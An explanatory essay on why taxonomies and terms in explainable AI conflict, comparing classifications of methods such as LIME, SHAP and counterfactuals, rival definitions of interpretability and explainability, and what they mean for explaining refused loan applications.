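Some conflicts arise because taxonomies treat answers to different questions as alternatives. The mixed taxonomies list "simplification", "feature relevance", "visual" and "local" side by side, although these describe, respectively, what a method builds, what it measures, how it presents the result and how much of the model it covers. Speith notes that LIME could plausibly go in all four classes. A bar chart of LIME's coefficients for the loan applicant, for example, would fit all four. Two of the mixed taxonomies also reserve "visual" and "local" for model-agnostic methods, so they have no proper place for a Grad-CAM heatmap.

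Some later taxonomies still mix different kinds of category. *DeformAr* (2025) describes a 2024 taxonomy for language models by Zhao and colleagues, which lists feature attribution, attention-based explanations, examples and concepts as types of method. Attention is a part of the model, while feature attribution is a kind of result, so a method that uses attention weights to attribute an answer to particular words fits both categories.

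Classes can overlap even when they sort methods by the same property. Molnar's textbook separates methods that return statistics about features from methods that return a readable model. LIME fits both classes because, as Søgaard points out, it returns a linear model that consists entirely of statistics about features. Schwalbe and Finzel call LIME a corner case because it both measures feature importance and approximates the model's decision boundary.

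A survey divided into chapters has to put each method in one of them, even if several would be reasonable. Vilone and Longo's *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* has chapters for numeric, rule-based, textual, visual and mixed explanations, and divides each one by type of model. A reader looking for methods for ensembles has to check four chapters, or all five for neural networks. The arrangement is consistent but convenient only for readers who start with the output format.

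Other conflicts come from definitions that authors never state. For example, DeepLIFT is perturbation-based if "perturbation" includes any comparison with a baseline, but the label fits much less well if the term means altering the input and rerunning the model many times.

Method names can be just as vague. Sarpong and Commey acknowledge that some entries in their own taxonomy depend on which version of layer-wise relevance propagation or DeepLIFT they treat as standard. "SHAP" is also ambiguous, because KernelSHAP needs only a model's inputs and outputs, whereas TreeSHAP needs the splits in its trees. Two authors who agree on how each version works could still disagree about whether SHAP is model-agnostic, because they mean different versions.

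### Testing the five families

The division of interpretability methods into five families has the same faults. It mixes access with the role of the user, and it has no family for models that are readable by design, such as the three-leaf loan tree.

DeforestVis, the system of Chatzimparmpas and colleagues that imitates a model with one-split trees, shows how much the families overlap:

| Family | Does DeforestVis belong? |
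|---|---|
| Model-agnostic | Yes. It needs only the model's inputs and predictions. |
| Tree ensembles | Only if the family includes methods that build an ensemble as well as methods that explain one. |
| Neural networks | No, although the model it explains may be a network. |
| Visual analytics | Yes. Its users explore the model through linked charts. |
| Interactive | Yes, if changing a threshold in the surrogate counts as changing the explanation. |

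DeforestVis therefore belongs to two to four families, depending on how we define them. Its classification also depends on how people use it. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues mention one goal of replacing an unintuitive model with the surrogate and using the surrogate for decisions. In that case, the one-split trees are the model itself, so the model is understandable by design, and changing a threshold changes real decisions.

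Interactive systems often belong to another family as well. Schwalbe and Finzel classify both CAIPI and EluciDebug as model-agnostic and post-hoc. These labels fit CAIPI, which can use any model that LIME can explain, but they are doubtful for EluciDebug, at least in the 2015 version, which depends on the parameters of a naive Bayes classifier. Schwalbe and Finzel cite a 2010 paper on the system, so their labels may reflect an earlier version.

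The five families are still a reasonable way to organise the subject, because they help readers rule out methods they can't use. For example, someone who can only send cases to a vendor's model can ignore any method that needs access to the model's splits or gradients. But the families overlap, so DeforestVis doesn't have to be assigned to only one.

### More dimensions and merged taxonomies

A taxonomy can describe a method with several labels when one is not enough, but too many labels prevent it from giving an overview. Speith reports that Sokol and Flach list more than 30 dimensions, which they use for detailed fact sheets about individual methods. Nobody can keep 30 dimensions in mind, and even with only two possible values for each, there would be over a billion combinations.

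Using too few dimensions is also a problem, because different methods can get the same classification. In August 2026, Innani and colleagues still used the traditional three, which they call stage, type and scope. Each has two possible values, so there are only eight combinations, and LIME and KernelSHAP share the same combination (after training, model-agnostic and local).

Schwalbe and Finzel tried to merge the existing taxonomies instead of adding another. They searched Google Scholar separately for taxonomies and general surveys, followed up the references, and reviewed over 70 surveys published up to early 2021. Each of the most detailed lists of properties included something the others lacked, which is a good reason to merge them. Schwalbe and Finzel then grouped synonyms and arranged everything under three headings: the problem to solve, the method that produces the explanation, and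 the evaluation.

To show that the result was usable, they classified more than 50 methods by seven criteria, including the task, the part of the model being explained and the form of the output. LIME and SHAP got the same entries for all seven. Yet LIME with q = 1/2 gives the loan applicant's debt 26.7 points, while the marginal Shapley value gives it 12. A reader choosing between them would need to know about the kernel width and the value function, which the seven criteria don't cover.

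Merging terms can also remove useful distinctions. Schwalbe and Finzel follow some earlier authors in using "fidelity" and "faithfulness" interchangeably, although a surrogate can produce the same outputs as a model for different reasons. They also call any helper model a surrogate, even one that approximates only one aspect of the original. This simplifies the vocabulary but makes "surrogate" a less informative label for a method.

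Speith's own merged taxonomy is smaller. It keeps the separate dimensions, adds one for how a method works and another for what it returns, and lets a method have several labels in each. LIME can then be classified as both a surrogate and a measure of feature relevance. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients could each have both of the conflicting labels.

Speith's merged taxonomy resolves some conflicts, but counterfactuals and TCAV, two of the disputed methods, fit less easily. Speith puts both under feature relevance, a label that none of the compared taxonomies had given to either. To tell them apart, Speith suggests two subclasses, one for methods that use the model's existing inputs and one for methods that use concepts chosen by a person.

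### Databases, decision trees and records of operations

Speith also proposes a searchable database of methods. A psychologist could sort it by type of result, and an engineer by the access each method needs, so nobody would have to agree on one order. But someone would have to classify hundreds of methods and keep the entries up to date, and people would still disagree about how to classify a method like DeepLIFT.

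A decision tree could guide people who don't know which properties to search for. Its first question might be whether the system already exists or there is still time to build a readable one. The bank's applicant could then reach counterfactuals through a question about what to change, and an auditor could reach the same method through different questions. Speith suggests different trees for different fields, because some methods may be unsuitable when lives are at stake. A tree would be the easiest option for a beginner, but the people who write its questions would make many of the beginner's decisions.

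*GFGE* (Zhong, October 2026) proposes recording the operations that produce an explanation, alongside the usual labels. It lists five kinds: interpreting the data, reading the model's internal structure, recording its outputs, analysing further, and selecting what to tell the recipient. These can occur in different orders and more than once. Each claim comes with a record of its source, the operation that produced it, any earlier claims it depends on, its scope, its assumptions and its limitations.

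For the loan applicant with both problems, simplified records might look like this:

| Operation | LIME | Marginal Shapley values | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the data | two yes-or-no features | the same, with all applicants as the reference group | debt can change, but a past missed payment cannot |
| Read the model | not needed | not needed | not needed |
| Record outputs | risks for the applicant and altered cases | risks for all four combinations | 70% now, 30% with low debt |
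| Further analysis | weighted linear fit with q = 1/2 | average over both orders of arrival | search for the smallest permitted change |
| Tell the applicant | missed payment 46.7, debt 26.7 | missed payment 22, debt 12 | "With low debt, your risk would be 30%" |

The records show why LIME and Shapley values give different numbers. Schwalbe and Finzel's table does not, because its entries for the two methods are identical. TreeSHAP would also have an entry for reading the model, because it uses the tree's splits. How a claim is classified also depends on its source. "A missed payment and high debt together give 70%" comes from reading the model if the rule is in the bank's own tree, but from further analysis if the rule is in a surrogate.

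Hybrid methods are easier to describe with a record of their steps than with a single label. Some recommendation systems use Shapley values to find the most influential features, then search for a counterfactual that changes those features. The record would list both analyses in order, followed by a check of the model's new output. It could also show what is missing, such as evidence that a person can make the suggested change.

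The main drawback is that a record is long and takes far more work to write and read than a label. The kinds of operation alone also do not distinguish LIME from KernelSHAP, because both methods interpret data, record outputs, analyse them and report the result, and differ only in the details. Zhong coded all the methods alone and compared the framework with two others on only three deliberately chosen cases. Nobody has yet tested whether the records help users, or whether independent coders would produce the same records. Coders could disagree about where one operation ends and the next begins.

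### Do taxonomies need to agree?

Speith does not think all the differences between taxonomies are mistakes, though conflicts would be a failure if taxonomies were strict descriptions of what exists. Speith compares this more lenient view to explanatory pluralism, the position in philosophy of science that several kinds of explanation can be legitimate. People also use taxonomies for different purposes. A rejected applicant mainly wants to know about one decision, a regulator wants to know whether the bank discriminates in general, and a developer may want to examine the model's internals. One way of grouping methods is unlikely to be best for all of them.

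The different labels for LIME are defensible because they describe properties that matter to different people. Someone developing a faster version cares that LIME fits a surrogate, while a loan officer cares that it ranks features. The same defence works for counterfactuals and TCAV, whose labels also describe different properties. It does not work for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, because McDermid and colleagues and Samek and Müller were both describing how the methods work. They may have meant different things by "perturbation", but a reader cannot tell from the labels alone.

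## Why the field has no agreed terms

Taxonomies conflict partly because authors leave words such as "perturbation" undefined. They often leave "interpretability" undefined too, and those who define it disagree about what it means.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noticed that papers often called a model interpretable without defining the term. After reviewing the literature, he concluded that researchers had no agreed definition, not even an unwritten one.

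### Four definitions of interpretability

Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else the model can tell us. Transparency has three levels:

- Simulatability: a person can work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the learning algorithm, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

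A model can be transparent at one level and opaque at another. Nobody could work through a regression with thousands of coefficients by hand, but mathematicians understand well how a computer fits one. Lipton therefore rejects the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks. To match a network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs that mean little to a reader, while the network can use the original data. Even a readable coefficient can mislead, since the one linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

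People are not transparent at any of these levels. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal, but nobody can trace the decision through the officer's brain. If giving reasons makes the officer interpretable, a black-box model with a good post-hoc explanation method might be interpretable too.

Three other definitions are influential. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Miller defines it as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and uses "explainability" as a synonym. Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models whose form is restricted so that they are useful to someone or respect what people know about the subject. For example, a bank could require that an extra missed payment never lowers the predicted risk. Rudin calls a model "explainable" if a second model, fitted afterwards,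 explains it.

Suppose a bank could use either the three-leaf loan tree or hundreds of boosted trees with a LIME explanation for each decision.

| Definition | Three-leaf tree | Boosted trees with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton | transparent: simulatable and decomposable | not simulatable, but has post-hoc explanations |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | interpretable if people can follow the tree | interpretable if people can follow the explanations |
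| Miller | depends on how well people grasp the cause of a decision | depends on the same thing |
| Rudin | interpretable | explainable but not interpretable |

The bank could truthfully advertise the boosted trees as interpretable under some of these definitions, but not under Rudin's. Under Miller's, the answer can also differ between readers of the same explanation.

Rudin's two definitions are the strictest about post-hoc methods, but they have gaps. The condition that a model be "useful to someone" excludes very little, because almost any accurate model meets it. A black box can also fall outside both definitions. The loan applicant's counterfactual, "With low debt, the predicted risk would have been 30%", comes from running the bank's own model again, without a second model.

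### Interpretability and explainability

Zhong finds three positions on how the words "interpretable" and "explainable" are related. Some researchers hold that interpretable models are explainable by default, because anyone who can see how a model works can explain its outputs. Others hold that explainable models are interpretable by default, but some interpretable models do not yield valid explanations. A third group uses the words as synonyms.

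The first two positions are easy to mix up. In the argument for the first, interpretability is sufficient for explainability, while in the second position it is necessary. Yet Zhong describes the first position as making interpretability a "prerequisite" for explainability, which means a necessary condition.

Earlier surveys had similar problems. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) lists six works that equate the two words and eight that distinguish them. It includes Lipton's article among the eight, but its introduction cites that article as an example of using the words interchangeably.

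For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues asked 15 specialists what "interpretability" and "explainability" meant to them. Seven said the terms were interchangeable. Ten said interpretability meant understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, and ten said explainability meant explaining a model's output. At least two of the seven who called the terms interchangeable must therefore also have tied interpretability to a model's inner workings.

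Practitioners used simpler and more consistent terms than researchers, the opposite of what we would expect if the confusion came from a lack of expertise. But this comparison includes only five or six researchers. The paper first describes its sample as ten people from industry and five from universities, and later as nine and six.

The study is also limited to people who work on language processing, interviewed between December 2023 and September 2024. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 people, and those who agreed to take part may have been unusually interested in the subject. The researchers warn against generalising from the counts. The interviews are good evidence that specialists disagree, but not of how common each view is.

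The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the words almost the other way round. In its *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, explainability refers to "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", and interpretability refers to what the output means, given the system's purpose. According to the guide, explainability can answer "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability can answer "why".

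| Statement about the loan model | Most of the specialists | NIST guide |
|---|---|---|
| "The model adds 40 points when an applicant has both problems" | interpretability | explainability |
| "Your risk is 70% because you have both problems" | explainability | interpretability |

For background, the guide refers readers to *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), where the reversal is less clear. That report gives the example of a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should see a mechanic. For the loan applicant, the explanation would be the steps that led to the 70%, and the interpretation might be "too risky to lend to". The reason for a particular output therefore belongs to explanation, as it did for most of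 the specialists, so NIST's own documents don't quite agree about which term covers "why".

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also defines explainability differently from the NIST guide, as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, adopted ISO's definition and says it is meant to answer the question "why", which the NIST guide assigns to interpretability. A company that wants to follow both ISO and NIST has to say whose vocabulary it is using.

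Many authors avoid the problem by not distinguishing "interpretable" from "explainable". In *Explainable AI*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that "interpretable" usually describes models that are understandable by design and "explainable" describes techniques for making results understandable, but they choose not to separate the two in their survey. Dhaini and colleagues also report the disagreement, then use "explainability" for both.

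### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

"Mechanistic interpretability" has no settled meaning either. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the term, and whether a simple probe counts as mechanistic depends on which use is meant.

| Use | What counts as mechanistic | Does a probe count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | finding causal mechanisms inside a network | no, unless the researcher also tests for causes |
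| Broad technical | any description of a network's internals | yes |
| Narrow cultural | work from the mechanistic interpretability community | depends on who did the research |
| Broad cultural | any interpretability research, especially on language models | yes |

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published from March 2020 to April 2021. At the time, interpretability research on images mostly used gradient-based heatmaps, which were attracting growing criticism. Olah wanted a name that distinguished the study of circuits from that work.

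The name suited research on images, where the approach was new. In 2021 the follow-up articles shifted to language models, which other researchers had already been studying in similar ways. Natural language processing researchers had published analyses of neural networks since at least 2016 and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. They used probes, studied single neurons and sometimes changed activations to test for causal effects.

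The newcomers often came from outside the field, and many worried that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers. Many established researchers did not know about this work, and some later complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods. Readers could therefore learn more from the word "mechanistic" about who wrote a paper than about its methods.

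The original contrast with heatmaps has also faded, because the newer community now uses gradient-based attribution too. A popular 2022 guide classified activation patching as mechanistic but did not apply that label to the paper it credited with the technique.

Saphra and Wiegreffe think that established researchers then adopted the label "mechanistic" partly because it attracted students and funding. That would explain the broadest use, in which all interpretability research is called mechanistic. Their account is a history of two communities, and they rely on public posts and their own knowledge of who belonged to which to date much of it, so other participants might tell it differently.

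Other researchers want to narrow the term further, some by requiring a complete causal path from a network's input to its output. This would exclude most of the early work, including the discovery of induction heads. These parts of a language model help it continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and copying what followed it, but this account doesn't explain how the model detects the repeating pattern.

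Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic:

- Model-level: it concerns the neural network itself, and not a larger system that adds tools or prompts.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network, and not just to a convenient simplification.
- Causal-mechanistic: it follows the process step by step, with no unexplained gaps.
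- Falsifiable: evidence could show that it is wrong.

These conditions exclude explanations that rely on a model's written reasoning, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi place at the level of the system. They also exclude correlations between activations and inputs, so a probe alone is not enough. If we take "no unexplained gaps" literally, even the account of how Llama gets from Dallas to Austin would fail, because it covers only some of the neurons in the graph.

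This strict definition makes clear what a researcher is claiming. But Saphra and Wiegreffe report that current work under the label rarely mentions causality, so the definition is probably closer to an ideal than to a description of the field. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't regard other kinds of interpretability research as useless.

They also distinguish two meanings of "faithfulness". Behavioural faithfulness, which circuit research often tests, requires only that the outputs match. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps to match, so a surrogate that gets the right outputs from the wrong feature would fail it.

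### "Model-agnostic" as a synonym for "post-hoc"

Writers sometimes confuse "model-agnostic" with "post-hoc". A post-hoc method explains a model that has already been trained, but it may work on only one kind of model, as Grad-CAM and TreeSHAP do. *Exploring Interpretability for Predictive Process Analytics* (Sindhgatta, Ouyang and Moreira, 2019) nevertheless states that post-hoc explanations come from a trained model, "and hence are model agnostic".

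Their own study used LIME, which is model-agnostic, and importance scores from XGBoost, which normally come from the trees' splits. This caused no problems because they had access to the trees. An auditor who can only query a vendor's model could lose time on a method that turns out to need the model's internals.

### Why nobody has settled the meanings

The history of the word "mechanistic" shows how separate communities can develop separate vocabularies even when they study the same models. Vocabularies differ more between disciplines. Graziani and colleagues found that EU legislation treats transparency as giving people meaningful information about a system's underlying logic, while engineers usually mean that they understand the system's parts and could simulate it. They use a car as an example: an engineer would judge its transparency by thinking of the pistons and the engine, while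 a legislator would think of whether the driver knows how to start, steer and stop it.

This difference is reasonable because the two audiences need different things. Broniatowski argues that whether a result is interpretable depends on who it is for. A developer looking for a bug in the loan model needs the formula. The applicant may only need to know that the bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 50%. If "interpretable" means "understandable to the person who needs it", the developer and the applicant will correctly apply the word to different things.

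People also use the same word for explanations of different objects. Lipton asks whether interpretability is a property of the features, the parameters, the model or the learning algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish a model from the system around it. A perfect account of the loan model would explain the 70% but not the refusal, which also depends on a cut-off that somebody at the bank chose. Two people could agree completely about the model and still disagree about whether the bank's decision is explainable.

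A standard measurement might force some agreement, but none exists. Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, say that people often conflate the two properties, and set out to measure each with psychological tests. If people's scores on the two tests regularly diverged, that would be evidence that the distinction is real, whereas if they always rose and fell together, one word would probably be enough. For now, researchers can define either word as they like with little risk that a result will contradict them. Zhong also proposes new definitions, in which interpretability is how well an observer can make sense of something and explainability is the capacity to communicate an understandable account, but acknowledges that these are not scales for measuring anything.

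### A legal duty that several methods could claim to meet

Loose terms matter more once somebody has a duty to explain. The US rules on refused loan applications, as Broniatowski quotes them, ask for the "principal reasons" and an accurate description of "the factors actually considered or scored". The quoted passage doesn't say how to find the principal reason. For the applicant with a missed payment and high debt, different methods would give different answers:

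| Method | Principal reason |
|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | missed payment (22 points, against 12 for debt) |
| Path-dependent Shapley values, debt-first tree | high debt (21 points, against 13) |
| Shapley values compared with someone who has only a missed payment | high debt (40 points, against 0) |
| Counterfactual limited to things the applicant can change | high debt |
| The bank's rule itself | the two together |

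A bank whose model uses two features could report both, but if the model uses dozens and the bank lists only a few reasons, its choice of method could decide which features the applicant hears about. The words "actually considered" seem to rule out some answers. For example, a lender that relied on conditional Shapley values might report a feature that the model never used.

A lender might also choose the method that gives the most convenient answer. Graziani and colleagues cite research on "fair washing", which means presenting rules that look fair as a description of an unfair model.

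European law also leaves room for different kinds of explanation. A recital of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" and to challenge it. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but do not create duties by themselves. Zhong notes that the transparency and oversight requirements of the GDPR and the EU AI Act depend on how a system is used, and that neither law requires the same kind of explanation for every output.

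Lipton suggests a more useful test for explanations that people should be able to contest. The explanation should make claims that could turn out to be false, and there should be a way to change the decision if they are. "With low debt, your risk would be 30%" meets the first condition, because anyone with access to the model can rerun it with low debt and check the result. "Your debt contributed 12 points" is harder to dispute, because the applicant would first need to know the value function and the reference group.

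The choice of definition could matter even more if a contract required an "explainable" model without defining the term, because suppliers could deliver different things and each claim to have met the requirement. A supplier following the NIST guide would describe how the model works, one using ISO's definition would list the factors that most affected a result, and one using Rudin's could fit a surrogate.

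### Would a common vocabulary help?

Graziani and colleagues made one of the broadest attempts to agree on terms. They invited 18 experts to a public meeting in April 2021 and drew on eight fields, including law, sociology, psychology and healthcare. They define an AI system as interpretable if someone can translate its workings and outcomes into language people understand without affecting the system's validity.

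The idea of translation works well for the loan tree, since "missed payment and high debt: 70%" preserves exactly what the tree does, but less well for surrogates, which usually change some of the predictions. Graziani and colleagues therefore allow approximations that preserve validity "as much as possible", but don't say how much error is too much. They also keep separate meanings for particular fields. In sociology, for example, interpretability has to establish trust between people and machines, which a model can fail to do even if it satisfies the general definition.

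Graziani and colleagues also had trouble applying their own terms. Their text recommends local methods for achieving interpretability, but in their table of methods, none of the four local families, which include local surrogates and counterfactuals, is listed as achieving it. Their proposal is still useful as a dictionary for people from different fields, and they say they want to raise awareness of the different meanings, not impose one set.

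Standards bodies have more influence, because companies and governments can refer to their definitions in contracts. ISO/IEC (2025) published a technical specification on explainability and interpretability in September 2025, but a copy costs 204 Swiss francs, which may discourage casual readers from looking up a definition. NIST once planned a guide to what it called the "complex entanglement of terminology and taxonomy", according to its *AI Research* page, which it no longer updates. NIST's *Measure* notes that the agency is also revising its risk guide, so its definitions may change, and the revision would be a good opportunity to settle which term refers to "why".

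A more radical option is to drop the word "interpretability" and name the specific property. A bank could say that its model is simulatable, or that its surrogate has an R-squared of 0.92. This would remove much of the ambiguity, but people would still need a word for the whole subject, if only to search for research on it. A replacement could also change meaning, as "mechanistic" did within a few years of being introduced to clarify a distinction.

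The variety of terms may do little harm. Researchers who define their terms can communicate well, and a reader of Rudin soon learns what "explainable" means there. The rediscovery of older methods in language processing did waste effort, but different words were probably not the main cause, since the two groups published in different places and often did not read each other's work. Most of the specialists Dhaini and colleagues interviewed still wanted common definitions, which they thought would help newcomers and people building products for the public.

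Lipton's remedy requires less agreement than a common vocabulary would. Anyone who claims that a model is interpretable should say which definition they mean and show that the model meets it. For a post-hoc method, they should also state its purpose and give evidence that it serves that purpose. This seems the most practical approach, because a bank could adopt it without waiting for NIST and ISO to agree. For example, a buyer can check the claim "Our loan officers can trace any decision through the tree" by asking a few loan officers to do it.
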